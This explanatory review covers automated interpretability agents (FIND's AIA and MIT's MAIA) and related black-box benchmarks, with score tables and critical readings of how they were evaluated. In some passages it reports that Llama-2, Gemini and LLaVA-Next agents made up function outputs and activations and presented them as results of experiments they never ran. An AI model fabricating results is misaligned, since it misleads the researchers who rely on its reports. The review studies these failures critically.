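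The agent already had a value for every integer near the drop, so more sampling would not have helped. It could not run its own code because its only command called the hidden function, but it could have compared the code with the outputs in the conversation. The first reply contained the value at 0, where the agent's code is wrong by 9.

### Scores by backbone

The agents scored below received no starting list of words and had to choose every input themselves. The two code columns show the share of functions reproduced successfully. The three description columns show the average share of FIND's three-way tests that the judge passed, where guessing scores 0.33. The last column shows the average number of exchanges between the agent and the function.

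| Backbone | Numeric code | String code | String descriptions | Concepts | Relations | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2, 70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2, 13B | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 1.4 |

GPT-4 scored highest in every column. Its two scores on string functions differ so much because FIND requires exact matches from code but often accepts a rough description. Schwettmann and colleagues found that functions with added complications were usually harder than simple ones.

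The Llama-2 scores are a poor measure of how well those models form hypotheses, because the models often ran no experiment. In one example, the 13-billion-parameter model was supposed to investigate the module for journalism. In its first message, it made up outputs of 0.8 for "dog", 0.4 for "tree", 0.6 for "car" and 0.3 for "house", presented them as results of running the function, and concluded that the function responded to physical objects. Schwettmann and colleagues tried several system prompts to get the Llama-2 models to use the command, but the problem remained even with the best one. The final description doesn't show that the evidence was invented, so the log has to be checked first.

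The paper's best-known figure is that its top agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, which Gordon reports as "almost half". The paper does not show the calculation, and the figure doesn't obviously follow from the published scores. If those scores are treated as success rates and weighted by the number of functions of each kind, GPT-4 fails on 42% of the functions when string functions are scored by their descriptions and 68% when they are scored by their code. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on how much detail a description is supposed to capture.

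### The agent against passive labelling

To test whether experimenting works better than reading a fixed set of examples, Schwettmann and colleagues ran two more conditions on the concept modules and relations. In the passive condition, the model received the function's outputs for FIND's ten starting words, only two of which were related to the function, and wrote a description without running any experiments. The paper labels this condition MILAN, after the 2022 captioning method, but the descriptions came from the same chat model that powered the agent. In the combined condition, the agent started from the same ten inputs and could then run its own experiments.

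| Backbone | Concepts: agent alone | Concepts: passive | Concepts: both | Relations: agent alone | Relations: passive | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2, 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

On concepts, the GPT-4 agent alone scored 0.56, far below the passive describer's 0.89. If each description either names the concept, so that the judge always chooses correctly, or is useless, so that the judge guesses, these scores mean that the agent found the concept about a third of the time and the passive describer about five times in six.

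The comparison is unequal because the passive describer started with two words that the researchers knew to be related to the concept, while the agent had to find such words first. It therefore measures a difference in information as well as in method. The passive condition is still closer to ordinary practice, where researchers usually have exemplars.

Comparing the passive and combined conditions is fairer, because both begin with the same ten inputs. Experimenting raised GPT-4's score by 0.18 on relations but did not change it on concepts, where both conditions scored 0.89. It raised GPT-3.5's score by 0.07 on concepts and 0.04 on relations. The gains on relations make sense. Two examples may be enough to reveal a concept module's topic, but a relation such as country to flag colour becomes clear only from several inputs of the right kind, and the agent can request more of them. The comparison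 is still imperfect, because the agent ended up with more data than the passive describer. A third condition, in which the passive describer received the same number of extra inputs chosen at random, would have shown how much the agent's choice of inputs helped.

The paper states that its agents outperform non-interactive methods, and Gordon repeats the claim. This holds for agents that start from the list of words, apart from a tie on concepts for GPT-4 and some tiny or negative differences for Llama-2. It doesn't hold for agents working alone. The GPT-3.5 agent scored lower than its passive counterpart by 0.42 on concepts and 0.27 on relations, and the GPT-4 agent scored higher only on relations, by 0.04. With 75 relations, three functions going from zero to full marks would produce that difference.

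### Narrow search and missed exceptions

The starting list helped so much because the agents searched narrowly. Schwettmann and colleagues report that they tended to begin with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which are uninformative about a module for the New York Times or for arachnids. GPT-4 then gave up quickly, after about four exchanges on average. GPT-3.5's scores also support this explanation. Alone, it scored 0.39 on concepts, against GPT-4's 0.56, but with the starting list it scored 0.88, against 0.89. Once it had a useful word, GPT-3.5 could work out the concept about as well as GPT-4 could, so most of the difference between their concept scores came from the search.

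Relations were easier to find without help, at least for GPT-4. The prompt suggests trying places, events and people, and 19 of the 25 relations take a place or a person as input. The other six take operas, books, animals or gemstones. An agent that followed the advice would soon try an input the function accepts, and it could learn much about the rule from a single answer, such as "Paris" for "France".

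Even with a good start, an agent can miss exceptions. GPT-4 almost never found them in relations, even though its prompt said that they might exist and asked it to describe them. To find the exception in the function that guesses gender from names, it would have had to try several names beginning with T. In Gordon's article, Tamar Rott Shaham, one of the paper's two lead authors, says the agents miss details because they don't sample enough, and that poor initial data may also limit them.

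That explanation is probably right for the exceptions, but the run on the hyperbolic tangent failed because the agent sampled densely and then ignored what it found. Schwettmann and colleagues propose better tools for choosing inputs, which would help with the first problem. The second requires a step in which the agent checks its answer against its own data.

### Black-box tests of later models

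Nobody appears to have published a rerun of FIND with a model from 2025 or 2026, so the scores above come from agents built on models that have long been superseded. Several research groups have tested newer models on similar tasks, where the model must work out what a hidden function does by querying it. Their scores cannot be compared directly with FIND's because the functions and the marking differ, but the experiments address questions that FIND left open.

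Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, added the kind of control that FIND lacked. They tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on three kinds of hidden rule: short programs that turn a list of numbers into one number, formal languages (rules about which strings of letters are allowed), and an equation from economics. Given only random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while Bayesian algorithms written for each task kept improving up to 100. When GPT-4o started with ten examples and could then make its own queries, its scores rose steadily with the number of queries.

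To test whether better data explained this, Geng and colleagues used what psychologists call a yoked design, giving the queries and answers from one GPT-4o run to a second copy of the model as plain observations. The second copy did worse than the first on all three kinds of rule. The queries were not especially informative for the Bayesian algorithms either, and Llama-3.3-70B did worse with GPT-4o's data than when it ran its own queries. A model therefore seems to benefit from running experiments itself, and not only from the results.

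The reason is less certain. The second copy didn't choose the queries, but it also didn't see the analysis that the first copy wrote along the way, and the analysis may matter more. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o scored 43.4 on the programs when it queried without any reasoning, 50.8 when it first analysed the data in its own words, and 19.2 when it had to state its hypothesis as Python code before querying.

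Geng and colleagues also had experts examine 20 failures on each kind of rule, all from runs with only random examples. On the equations, 16 failures came from overlooking, in which the model neglected some of the data or drew a conclusion without checking it. GPT-4 failed this way on the hyperbolic tangent in FIND. On the programs, 17 came from overcomplication, in which the model inferred a rule more elaborate than the real one.

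An AIA is supposed to adjust its experiments as results come in. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer models do this. Its benchmark, ORACLE, has 96 hidden systems, including ciphers, logic circuits and game opponents with a fixed strategy. OpenAI's o3 did best of 19 models, averaging above 70% on most of the easy systems and about 40% on most of the hard ones. In one experiment on ciphers and circuits, three strong reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini) made ten queries under two conditions, seeing each answer immediately or seeing all the answers only at the end. Their scores were nearly the same in both. On an easy circuit with eight inputs, o4-mini mostly switched on one input at a time, in order, whether or not it could see the answers. Such queries give little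 information about how the inputs combine, and the model got none of the test questions right.

The two studies are compatible. Yin and colleagues let the model choose its own queries in both conditions and varied only when it received the answers, while Geng and colleagues compared a model that chose its queries with one that did not. Both results would follow if models benefit from testing their own ideas but plan most of the tests in advance. However, the studies used different models and tasks, and Yin and colleagues' comparison covered only three models and two of their six kinds of task.

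*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) more closely resembles FIND's string functions and contains 1,114 hidden Python functions. The agent starts with ten examples and may see up to 30. It may also submit its code twice to a checker, which looks for an input on which the code and the hidden function disagree and, if it finds one, returns that input with both outputs. An agent with such a checker would have learned at once that its hyperbolic tangent code was wrong.

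OpenAI's o3-mini was the best of 18 models on CodeARC, with 52.7% of the functions correct, while GPT-4o got 28.7%. The scores rose to 59.5% and 37.8% when the models could also see the function's name, so some of the success in that version came from guessing what a function with that name would do. Schwettmann and colleagues had suggested fine-tuning to improve interpretability agents. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to imitate a GPT-4o agent that could read the hidden code while it chose its queries. The Llama model's success rate rose by up to 31% relative to its rate before fine-tuning.

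Another possibility is to take the choice of input away from the language model. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, have the language model propose many candidate programs that fit the examples so far, and a separate algorithm then calculates which input would best tell them apart. It picks the input $x$ with the largest expected information gain:

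$$H[p(\cdot \mid D)] - \sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\, H[p(\cdot \mid D \cup \{(x,y)\})]$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples so far, $p(\cdot \mid D)$ is the probability of each group of equivalent candidates, $y$ is a possible output, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after the answer.

For example, if the three descriptions of the bow-tie unit ("bow ties", "dogs in bow ties" and "anything round a dog's neck") are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. All three predict a low activation when the bow tie is erased, so testing that image provides no information. Replacing the bow tie with a plain collar either confirms the third description or rules it out, for an expected gain of 0.92 bits. An image of a cat in the same bow tie has the same expected gain, so the algorithm would choose one of these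 two images.

The method stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half of the probability. Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of queries this takes. For example, nine are enough if the right group starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and every answer is sure to provide at least one bit of information. The method can still choose the wrong group if one that started with a higher probability fits all the answers. In most of the settings tested on CodeARC, it beat an agent that relied on the language model alone, by up to 22 percentage points and with up to 10.5 fewer examples. The method assumes that the hidden function always returns the same output for the same input. In its current form, it would therefore suit FIND's string functions but not the benchmark's noisy numeric ones, where a single random error could rule out the right answer.

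The best agents of 2026 do much better on some of these tasks. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that writes its current theory of an unfamiliar environment as a program it can run and test, while other agents keep notes in prose. Running on GPT-6 Astra, it solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a set of games with hidden rules. But according to the paper's introduction, even the strongest models do worse than people on benchmarks of this kind.

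*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is closer to interpretability because its agents investigate features that a sparse autoencoder has found in a real model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to split a model's activations into more interpretable parts. Kimi K3 was the best agent with 65.8, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 65.4, while the benchmark's expert reference scored 85.6. The agents did worst at changing a feature to alter the model's output (steering), where Kimi K3 scored 30.3 and the expert 57.8.

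## MAIA: an agent that makes and edits images to test a neuron (2024)

The AIA could submit words, strings and numbers but not pictures, so it could not investigate a vision model. The same MIT group then built MAIA, an agent that could, and described it in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024). MAIA is built on GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that takes images as well as text.

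Atkinson and Feucht write that MAIA adds image tools to OpenAI's explain-and-simulate method, along with a loop in which the agent proposes inputs and examines the results. They suspect that the loop matters more. The AIA already had a loop, however, so MAIA's main addition to that agent is a much wider choice of experiments.

### A library in place of a single command

MAIA writes short Python programs, whereas the AIA had a single command. Its system prompt documents a code library, and at each step the model writes one function that uses the library. A Python interpreter runs the function and returns the output, including any images, to the model.

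The library has two classes, or bundles of related functions. The `System` class represents the unit under investigation. A program specifies the subject model, layer and unit number, and can then run the unit on any list of images. For each image, it gets back the unit's highest activation across the image and a copy of the image with everything darkened except the region that activated the unit most. A FIND function returned only its output, without showing the AIA which part of an input mattered. The class works with any vision model and needs no further training.

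The second class, `Tools`, contains the functions that prepare inputs and help to interpret results.

A separate prompt gives the model the task of describing the visual concepts that activate the unit most. After each result, the model summarises what the activating images have in common, lists hypotheses ranging from general to very specific, and writes a program to test them. Rott Shaham and colleagues instruct it to continue until it has proved or disproved every hypothesis. Its final answer is a longer description and a short label, such as "wheels on cars", with a separate label for each concept if the unit responds to several. Listing rival hypotheses improves on the AIA, which considered only one idea at a time in its road transport run.

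### Real photographs as a starting point

The `dataset_exemplars` tool runs ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 labelled photographs through the subject model. It returns the 15 images that activate the unit most, with their activations and the active regions highlighted. MAIA often begins with this tool.

MAIA starts with 15 exemplars, images known to activate the unit, so it can use its experiments to find out why they do. This addresses the AIA's worst fault, its narrow search for a first input that activates the unit.

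The tool is less useful for finding a second concept. The 15 exemplars are 0.03% of the collection, so if a unit responds strongly to dog faces and a little less strongly to cupcakes, all 15 may show dogs. The agent then has to come up with cupcakes on its own. Its prompt includes a warning that a unit may respond to unrelated things, but a similar warning about exceptions did little to help GPT-4 on FIND.

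### Making and editing pictures

With `text2image`, MAIA writes prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator from 2022, and gets one picture per prompt. It can therefore test the unit on things that the photographs do not contain, or put the same object in different settings. In one of the paper's examples, MAIA tests a bow tie on a pet and on a child. MIT CSAIL's project page, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), illustrates the tool with a neuron for tennis balls.

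Pictures generated from different prompts make a poor controlled comparison. A dog with a bow tie and a dog without one may also differ in breed, pose, lighting and background, any of which could change the activation. The `edit_images` tool is meant to solve this problem by using InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, and returning each original next to its edited version. If the edit changes only one thing, any difference in activation within the pair must come from that change. Edits can also produce combinations that no dataset is likely to contain, such as a horse with antelope horns. The AIA had no equivalent for FIND's word modules, since changing "scooter" to "bicycle" also changes other things about the word.

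In the main text of the paper, `edit_images` takes an image and an instruction, but in the documentation that MAIA receives, it takes a text prompt and an instruction, generates a picture from the prompt and then edits that picture. MAIA therefore cannot use the tool to edit any of the 15 photographs. It first has to guess what matters in them and recreate that in a generated picture. If that picture barely activates the unit, removing something from it will reveal little.

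### A second pair of eyes and a log

Two further tools use another copy of GPT-4V that has not seen the hypotheses or any earlier results. `describe_images` describes the highlighted region of each picture, and `summarize_images` summarizes what a group of pictures has in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues added these tools to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, an agent that expects bow ties may see one in any dark shape below a face.

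This safeguard is partial. MAIA decides when to use it, and the researchers observed that it did so when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images combined several things. It is therefore least likely to use the tool when it is confident in a wrong hypothesis, which is when a check would help most. The fresh copy is also the same model, so it shares any general weakness in how GPT-4V reads images. Because the tool summarizes what images have in common, it is also less useful for polysemantic units, which may respond to things as different as dog faces and cupcakes.

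Finally, `log_experiment` records activations, pictures, titles and notes. MAIA's later experiments can use only the results it has logged. The researchers tell it to end each experiment by logging, but they let it choose what to record. This saves space compared with the AIA, which kept every result in its conversation, but it also lets the agent leave out an awkward result.

Take the imaginary bow-tie unit again, whose exemplars all show dogs in bow ties. A program that tests the three rival descriptions could look like this:

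```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    prompts = ["a dog wearing a bow tie"] * 2
    edits = ["replace the bow tie with a plain collar",
             "replace the dog with a cat"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
    activations, maps = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(maps, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, maps, titles, notes)
```

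The editing tool returns two pairs of pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron's activation is 6.0 for the first dog and falls to 1.1 when the collar replaces the bow tie, while it is 5.7 for the second dog and 5.9 for the cat that replaces it. The first pair counts against "anything round a dog's neck" and the second against "dogs in bow ties", which leaves only "bow ties". The fresh copy's descriptions are a check on the pictures, because they would show whether the highlighted region of the last one contains a bow tie.

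### An investigation of a real neuron

MIT CSAIL's July 2024 news article *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes MAIA working on a similar problem with a real neuron. A user asked MAIA to describe what the neuron detects. MAIA first called the exemplar tool, which returned photographs of people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks.

MAIA proposed three hypotheses about what the neuron responds to, which were facial expressions, chins and neckties. All three fit the exemplars, because a portrait of someone in formal dress usually shows a face, chin and tie close together. The highlighted regions may not distinguish these hypotheses either, since activation maps in deep layers are coarse and one patch can cover both the chin and the knot of the tie.

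MAIA then generated and edited pictures to test each hypothesis separately. In one experiment it added a bow tie to a picture of a human face:

| Hypothesis | What the edit changes | Predicted effect on the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | Nothing, since the expression stays the same | None |
| Chins | Nothing, since the chin is still there | None |
| Neckties | Neckwear appears | Increase |

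The activation went up, which only the third hypothesis predicted. In the article, Rott Shaham says that this approach lets the researchers determine the specific cause of a neuron's activity, "much like a real scientific experiment".

The experiment is well designed, but "specific cause" is a little strong for a single edit. The edit shows that neckwear raises the activation on a face, but not whether the face is necessary. A bow tie lying on a table would test that. The paper's own example of bow ties on a pet and on a child would not, because both have faces. The edit also does not distinguish bow ties from long ties or stiff collars. MIT CSAIL gives the direction of the change but not its size. If the edited face activates the neuron as strongly as the exemplars do, neckwear probably explains most of the response. If the increase is small, something else in the exemplars must contribute.

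### Stopping too early

In another published run, MAIA made a mistake at this stage. It generated an underwater scene that activated the unit more strongly than any of the exemplars, ran no further tests, and gave a description that fitted only that picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues classify this as confirmation bias and report that it sometimes happens when a generated image activates a unit more strongly than the exemplars. MIT CSAIL lists a related failure, in which MAIA overfits to one experiment and draws a conclusion from minimal evidence.

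One high activation is weak evidence of what a unit responds to, because a picture contains many things at once. In an underwater scene, the unit might be responding to the colour blue, blurred light, a fish or the texture of coral. The next step was to vary the scene one element at a time, which MAIA had the tools to do.

The paper attributes the failure to the agent, but MAIA's instructions may contribute. The prompt includes the sentence "Only update your hypotheses if image activation values are higher than previous experiments." Read literally, this tells MAIA to ignore low activations, which are often the most informative results. In the bow-tie example, the drop to 1.1 eliminated one hypothesis, and the high values alone would have eliminated only one of the other two. The log has a similar bias. Its reminder to continue experimenting appears only when activations are below a threshold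 that the exemplar tool sets, so an image like the underwater scene would remove one of the few prompts to continue. The researchers do not test whether different wording would help.

Small samples are a separate problem. The generator returns one picture per prompt, and the examples in MAIA's documentation mostly use one picture per condition. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one picture in five does not match its prompt and that each mismatch gives a misleading activation. A test with one picture then misleads 20% of the time. Taking the majority result from three pictures per condition lowers the rate to about 10%, and using five lowers it to about 6%.

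For comparison, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave eight human interpretability researchers the same instructions and library as MAIA. The researchers interacted with the system a median of seven times per neuron, and up to 39 times on the more difficult ones.

MAIA also has no required step for checking its final answer against its own data. The AIA lacked this step too, and gave a wrong answer on the hyperbolic tangent as a result. MAIA can run code, but it cannot run a label such as "wheels on cars". To check that label, it would have to predict which new pictures will activate the unit, generate them and compare the results with its predictions. Rott Shaham and colleagues do something similar when they evaluate MAIA's labels, but MAIA does not have to do it before it answers.

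Even a successful run gives only a partial account of the unit. MAIA looks for the inputs that produce the highest activations, so its descriptions give little information about moderate responses or inputs that lower the activation. It also has no tool for changing a unit's activation, so it cannot determine what the unit contributes to the rest of the network.

### Pictures that do not match the instruction

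Rott Shaham and colleagues describe several ways the editing and generating tools fail. InstructPix2Pix sometimes leaves in place the object it was supposed to remove, removes a different object, or changes too much or too little of the picture. It has trouble with edits that refer to other objects in the scene and with unusual edits, such as replacing a person with a vase. Stable Diffusion 1.5 adds or omits things, assigns properties to the wrong object, and handles negative requests badly, so it may draw a flag when asked for a flagpole without one.

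These errors matter because MAIA may rely on its editing instruction rather than the resulting image. Suppose it instructs the editor to remove the bow tie, the editor fails, and the activation stays at 6.0. If MAIA treats the bow tie as gone, it will wrongly conclude that the unit does not need one. The researchers report that such errors sometimes lead MAIA to a wrong answer.

The documentation therefore tells MAIA to avoid words like "remove" and ask for a replacement instead, as in "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt". This is sensible because image models handle a description of what should be there better than a description of what should not. The instruction reduces the failures but doesn't eliminate them.

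Replacing an object makes the comparison slightly less clean than removing it, because the edit also adds a new object. If a unit responds to anything round the neck, swapping a bow tie for a collar will leave the activation high, and MAIA has to recognise that the collar is responsible. Trying several different replacements would guard against this, but repeating the same one would not. The earlier calculation about sample size also assumes that failures happen at random, so it doesn't hold if the editor can never turn a person into a vase, however many times MAIA tries.

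MAIA's descriptions improved when the researchers replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's generator, which suggested to them that the agent's tools limit it more than its ability to use them. They kept the weaker generator as the standard because proprietary tools cost money and have rate limits. Their conclusion about the tools fits the failed edits well, but it doesn't explain the underwater run, where the agent stopped investigating after the generator produced a picture that activated the unit very strongly, which a better generator would not have prevented.

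The researchers write that MAIA needs human supervision to catch confirmation bias and faulty images, and that it supplements human oversight rather than replacing it. They also caution that if MAIA finds no problem in a model, that does not prove there is none.

### The same agent in 2025, and other backbones

Rott Shaham and colleagues presented the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2024 and revised it in February 2025. Both versions describe the same agent, which uses GPT-4V as its backbone and Stable Diffusion 1.5 and InstructPix2Pix for its image tools, so the revision's results still come from a 2023 model. The demonstrations on MIT CSAIL's project page use the same exemplar, generation and editing functions.

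The researchers also tried replacing GPT-4V as the backbone with LLaVA-Next, an open vision-language model built from Meta's LLaMA, and with Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Google offered free at up to 60 requests a minute. Both models interpreted the task correctly and wrote programs that used the two classes, but neither performed nearly as well as GPT-4V.

The most basic problem with both models was that they described the images they got back instead of revising their hypotheses. The researchers suspect that both had learned to caption images and that fine-tuning might correct this. Both also invented results, as Llama-2 had done in the AIA. When Gemini received the activation and highlighted image for "a dog standing on the grass", it replied with an activation of 14.21 for a cat lying on the grass, an image that no tool had generated. The dog prompt itself came from the examples in MAIA's documentation,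 which both models often copied instead of designing new experiments.

Much of the code LLaVA-Next wrote also did not run, and the model could take in only one image per exchange. When the researchers showed it several images in a row, it focused on the last one. This limitation makes it hard to use the exemplar tool, which is useful for comparing 15 photographs, or the editing tool, which returns images in pairs.

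## How well MAIA described neurons (2024)

Rott Shaham and colleagues scored MAIA's final descriptions of real and artificial neurons. For real neurons, they tested whether a description predicts which new images will activate the neuron. The artificial neurons, like FIND's functions, have known correct descriptions. The researchers also removed or replaced some of MAIA's tools to measure how much each contributed.

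### Predicting a neuron's response to new images

The real neurons came from three networks. ResNet-152 is a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. DINO is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and it was trained on images without labels. The third network is the ResNet-50 version of CLIP's image encoder. The researchers drew 100 neurons at random from each network, taking more from the later layers, whose features are easier to interpret.

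MAIA and MILAN described all 300 units. The eight human researchers used the same instructions and tools as MAIA to describe a quarter of the units in each layer, about 25 per network. Only one person described each of these units.

The researchers call their method a predictive evaluation. For one neuron, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly, plus seven for unrelated, neutral images. For "intricate masks", the first group might include "a Venetian mask" and the second "a red bus".
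2. GPT-4 does the same for the other descriptions of that neuron, and all the prompts go into one pool. Three descriptions give 42 prompts.
3. A second instance of GPT-4 takes each description in turn and picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3 draws the images, and the researchers run the neuron on them.
5. They average the activations on the best-fitting images and, separately, on the worst-fitting ones.

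A good description should give a high first average and a low second one.

The pool is there to catch incomplete descriptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 8 for trains, 7 for dogs and 1 for everything else. If each description were tested only on its own prompts, "trains" would average 8 on its strong images and 1 on its neutral ones, a difference of 7. The complete description, "trains or dogs", might be tested on four trains and three dogs, for an average of about 7.6 and a difference of 6.6, so the incomplete description would score higher. With a shared pool, GPT-4 may pick a dog prompt as one of the seven that fit "trains" least. A single dog raises the neutral average to about 1.9 and cuts the difference to 6.1, which is lower than the complete description's 6.6.

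This works only if GPT-4 picks a dog prompt from a pool that also holds 21 prompts for unrelated images, and if at least one of the descriptions mentions dogs. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation and say that the test mainly distinguishes between labelling methods. If every method misses the dogs, none is penalised. For the three-quarters of units that no human described, the pool presumably held prompts from fewer descriptions, which makes such a miss more likely.

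The test is also weak at catching descriptions that are too narrow. For the imaginary bow-tie unit, "dogs in bow ties" would score well, because dogs in bow ties activate the unit and a red bus does not. A cat in a bow tie would expose the mistake if it were among the neutral images, but GPT-4 is unlikely to rank it among the seven worst fits for that description.

### Scores on three networks

Each cell below gives the average activation on the best-fitting images, then on the worst-fitting ones. CLIP-Dissect, the 2022 method that matches a neuron's activations to a list of words, appears only in the paper's appendix.

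| Network | MILAN | MAIA | CLIP-Dissect | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 3.37 / 1.14 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.36 / 1.55 | 3.29 / 1.89 |
| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 0.44 / −0.20 | 2.75 / −0.55 |

Three of the DINO figures in the table differ from the paper's. The paper gives a neutral average of 0.54 for MAIA and averages of 1.97 and −0.23 for the experts, but these don't match its own results by layer. The table uses averages calculated from those results, weighted by the number of units in each layer.

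MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks, and nearly all of its lead came from a few deep layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, the difference between strong and neutral images was 5.36 for MAIA and 3.37 for MILAN. In the three blocks before it, the differences were 0.09, 0.12 and 0.58 for MAIA and 0.09, 0.06 and 0.56 for MILAN. On the other two networks, the last block of CLIP's encoder and the ninth layer of DINO each accounted for roughly four-fifths of the lead.

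In many earlier layers, no method's descriptions separated the two groups of images well, and the experts' descriptions sometimes did worse than chance. Early layers tend to detect edges, colours and simple textures, which occur in almost any picture, so "a red bus" may not be neutral for them. In DINO's eleventh layer, by contrast, even the best-fitting images had negative average activations under every method, the experts' included, which suggests that nobody had found what activates these neurons.

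CLIP-Dissect did about as well as MAIA on two of the networks. The difference between strong and neutral images was 2.23 for CLIP-Dissect and 2.17 for MAIA on ResNet-152, and 1.81 and 1.66 on CLIP's encoder. MAIA was far ahead only on DINO, by 2.15 to 0.64. CLIP-Dissect runs no experiments, so this result weakens the case for using an agent on the two convolutional networks. The comparison is uncertain because the paper describes a prompt pool built from the MAIA, MILAN and human descriptions, and doesn't explain how CLIP-Dissect's labels entered the test.

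Raw averages give more weight to neurons with large activations. To correct for this in the two convolutional networks, whose activations start at zero, the researchers divided each neuron's activations by their 95th percentile, the level that only 5% of them exceed. On ResNet-152, the average on strong images was then 1.63 for MAIA, 1.51 for MILAN and 2.34 for the experts. On CLIP's encoder, it was 1.90 for MAIA, 1.53 for MILAN and 1.40 for the experts. The researchers report the same trends as before, which is true of the ranking. But on ResNet-152, normalising reduced MAIA's relative lead over MILAN from 17% to 8% and increased the experts' lead over MAIA from 19% to 44%. *CoSy* (2024), which also scores descriptions on generated images, divides by the neuron's normal variation instead. Later work raised other objections to testing on generated images at all.

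The columns for MAIA and the experts also cover different sets of neurons, since MAIA's averages include all 100 units per network and the experts' include only about 25. In DINO's ninth layer, where the experts' lead is largest, their average of 8.64 is based on about six neurons.

### Can a person use the description?

Rott Shaham and colleagues avoided both problems in another test, which used real photographs and scored every method on the same neurons. Mechanical Turk workers read a description of a neuron, then saw four sets of four ImageNet photographs. One set activated the neuron strongly, and the other three were random. The workers had to pick the set that activated the neuron strongly, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test covered 25 neurons per network, and ten people judged each description.

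| Correct choices | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

On every network, MAIA's descriptions were more useful than MILAN's, by 8 to 19 percentage points, but less useful than the experts', by 4 to 14 points. In this comparison, the paper's fairest with experts, the experts had a clear lead over MAIA on DINO, a probable one on ResNet-152 and perhaps none on CLIP.

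The published margins of error, about 4 to 6 points, are what the usual formula gives for 250 independent answers. But the answers are not independent, because ten people judged each description and a single bad description could produce ten wrong answers. The true margins are therefore wider, and a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

Random photographs also make the task easy even with a vague description. For a neuron that responds to bow ties, "formal clothes" would usually be enough to identify the right set. FIND's three-way tests are lenient for the same reason.

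The paper's abstract calls MAIA's descriptions "comparable to those generated by expert human experimenters". On real neurons, this claim is reasonable for CLIP's encoder but generous for DINO. The experts could use only MAIA's tools, so the tools' failures would have misled them too. The comparison shows how well MAIA uses these tools relative to people. A specialist with better tools and more time might do much better.

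### Synthetic neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues built synthetic neurons so that they could compare MAIA's descriptions with known correct answers. A synthetic neuron is a program that behaves like a vision unit with a selectivity chosen in advance. It uses two existing models. Grounded DINO, an object detector distinct from the DINO network above, takes a short text such as "tail", draws boxes around anything in the picture that matches, and scores each match. The program discards boxes that score below a threshold. SAM, a model that separates objects from their surroundings, then traces the outline of the object in each remaining box. The neuron's activation is Grounded DINO's score, and its highlighted region is the outline, slightly enlarged to resemble a real neuron's activation map.

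MAIA investigates these neurons with the same tools it uses on real ones. The exemplars for each neuron are the 15 images with the highest scores in CC3M, a large set of captioned web images.

The paper describes 85 synthetic neurons, but its appendix lists 88. Of those listed, 45 respond to a single concept, such as stripes or pizza. Another 24 imitate polysemantic neurons and respond to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. The remaining 19 are conditional and respond to one concept only when another is present. For example, one responds to dogs only if there is also a leash.

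Conditional neurons are a good test of whether an agent experiments. The program highlights only the first concept, so the exemplars for a neuron that responds to dogs only when a leash is present show the dogs highlighted and the leash darkened. A method that describes the highlighted regions would probably answer "dogs". An agent that generates a dog without a leash would see the activation disappear and could infer that the neuron also requires a leash.

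The program simulates polysemantic neurons unrealistically when both concepts appear in one picture, because it returns the mean of their two scores. If a dog alone scores 0.8 and a car alone scores 0.4, a picture of both scores 0.6. Adding the car lowers the activation even though the neuron responds to cars, so an agent could reasonably conclude that cars inhibit the neuron.

Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged the descriptions in a two-alternative forced choice. For each neuron, they saw the correct answer and picked which of two descriptions matched it better. The experts had again described a quarter of the neurons, about 21.

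| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 0.73 |
| MAIA against experts | 0.53 |
| Experts against MILAN | 0.83 |

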